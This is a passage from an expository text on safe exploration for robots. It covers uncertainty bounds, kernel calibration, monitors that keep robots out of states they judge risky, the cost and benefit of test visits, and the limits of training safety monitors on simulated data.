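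A robot on sand or ice may slide off its path, so Shinde and colleagues add two conditions for movement on a grid. Every place where the robot might end up must be safe, and from each of them it must have a guaranteed way back to the known area, even if it slips at random. Their version for continuous spaces drops the guaranteed way back, so the robot could get stuck. Both versions assume that engineers already know the probabilities of the robot's random movements, and the robot learns only where the dangers are.

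Strict bounds can stop exploration. Shinde and colleagues suggest that a stuck robot could repeatedly multiply the width of its bounds by 0.99 until it finds a way forward or the width reaches a minimum. Forty such steps reduce a margin of three standard deviations to two. If the model is right, this raises the chance that a location is more dangerous than its upper bound from about 0.1 percent to 2.3 percent. The robot has learned nothing new, so it can move more freely only by accepting more risk. Shinde and colleagues also suggest reporting the change to the user before the robot moves.

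Exploration also requires the bounds to hold just beyond the places the robot has visited. Tonini and colleagues compared several kernels on the simpler of their two systems. With the common squared-exponential kernel, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value at only 34 percent of test points. Two kernels that allow rougher functions reached 27 and 74.5 percent, and only a kernel with the same form as the true function reached 100 percent. They recommend widening the intervals until they contain at least 95 percent of a held-out set of data. If that set comes from places the robot has already visited, the correction may be too small for new places. They have tested the method only in simulation.

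### When alarms prevent learning

A monitor that bars rarely visited states also blocks the data that would narrow their intervals. If it overestimates a state's risk, the robot stops visiting and the estimate stays too high, whereas after an underestimate the robot keeps visiting and its failures raise the estimate.

Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 areas, each with a true failure risk of 10 percent per visit. The robot visits each area three times, and the monitor then bars any area where the 95 percent upper bound on that risk is above 0.6. With a uniform prior, the bound is 0.53 after three clean visits and 0.75 after one failure in three. About 271 areas will have at least one failure, and the monitor will bar them permanently, although they are no more dangerous than the others. Further operation won't correct this, because all the new data will come from the areas that are still open.

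Alarms limit the evidence even when the robot does enter an area. If an alarm stops the robot halfway and nothing goes wrong, the record doesn't show whether the robot would have failed had it continued. An engineer who counts every such visit as clean may underestimate the risk, because the alarm may have prevented a failure.

Occasional test visits can break this cycle, and they may save more than they cost. With a uniform prior, the mean risk after one clean visit is one third. At the earlier costs of €1,000 for a violation and €300 for a detour, entering costs €333 on average, so a monitor that minimises the expected cost of each trip will always choose the detour. One more visit costs an extra €33 on average and has a two in three chance of going well. If it does, the mean risk falls to one quarter, and entering becomes €50 cheaper than the detour. If the robot needs to pass the area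 100 times, that one visit saves about €3,300 on average.

This calculation is reasonable when the risk is damaged boxes, but not when people could be injured. Where people are at risk, the robot could make its test visits at low speed, with someone ready to stop it. That keeps the safety standard in place, but engineers then have to justify applying data from slow, supervised visits to normal operation.

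### The limits of simulated data

Simulation avoids the danger of test visits, and most of the methods above depend on it. In *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) also train driving monitors on synthetic data, in which violations may be very rare. Shinde and colleagues note that many methods for learning safe behaviour need a fairly accurate simulator.

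Simulated visits narrow the interval around the simulator's risk, which may differ from the real risk. Suppose a simulated robot fails on 500 of 10,000 visits to the loading bay, giving a credible interval of 4.6 to 5.4 percent. If the real risk is 15 percent, the monitor will use an interval that is narrow but far too low. The bay's real record of one failure in ten visits could not reveal the error, because that result has a probability of 32 percent if the risk is 5 percent and 35 percent if it is 15 percent.

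Engineers can check the simulator against the 1,000 real visits to the corridor. A mismatch would be a clear warning, but agreement would be weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate in the bay, because its builders probably had little data from there either. It is safer to treat simulated visits like the corridor's data and count them as only a few real visits.

Simulation can also show which real tests are most useful. If it identifies the bay as the place where a wide interval most affects the alarm, staff can drive the robot there instead of waiting for it to go. Starting from a uniform prior, 53 clean visits would put the risk below 0.054 with 95 percent confidence. Ordinary operation would take about 530,000 steps to produce that many visits to a state that the robot meets once in 10,000 steps. Staff cannot do the same for a state that is too dangerous to create deliberately, such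 as a near-collision on a runway.
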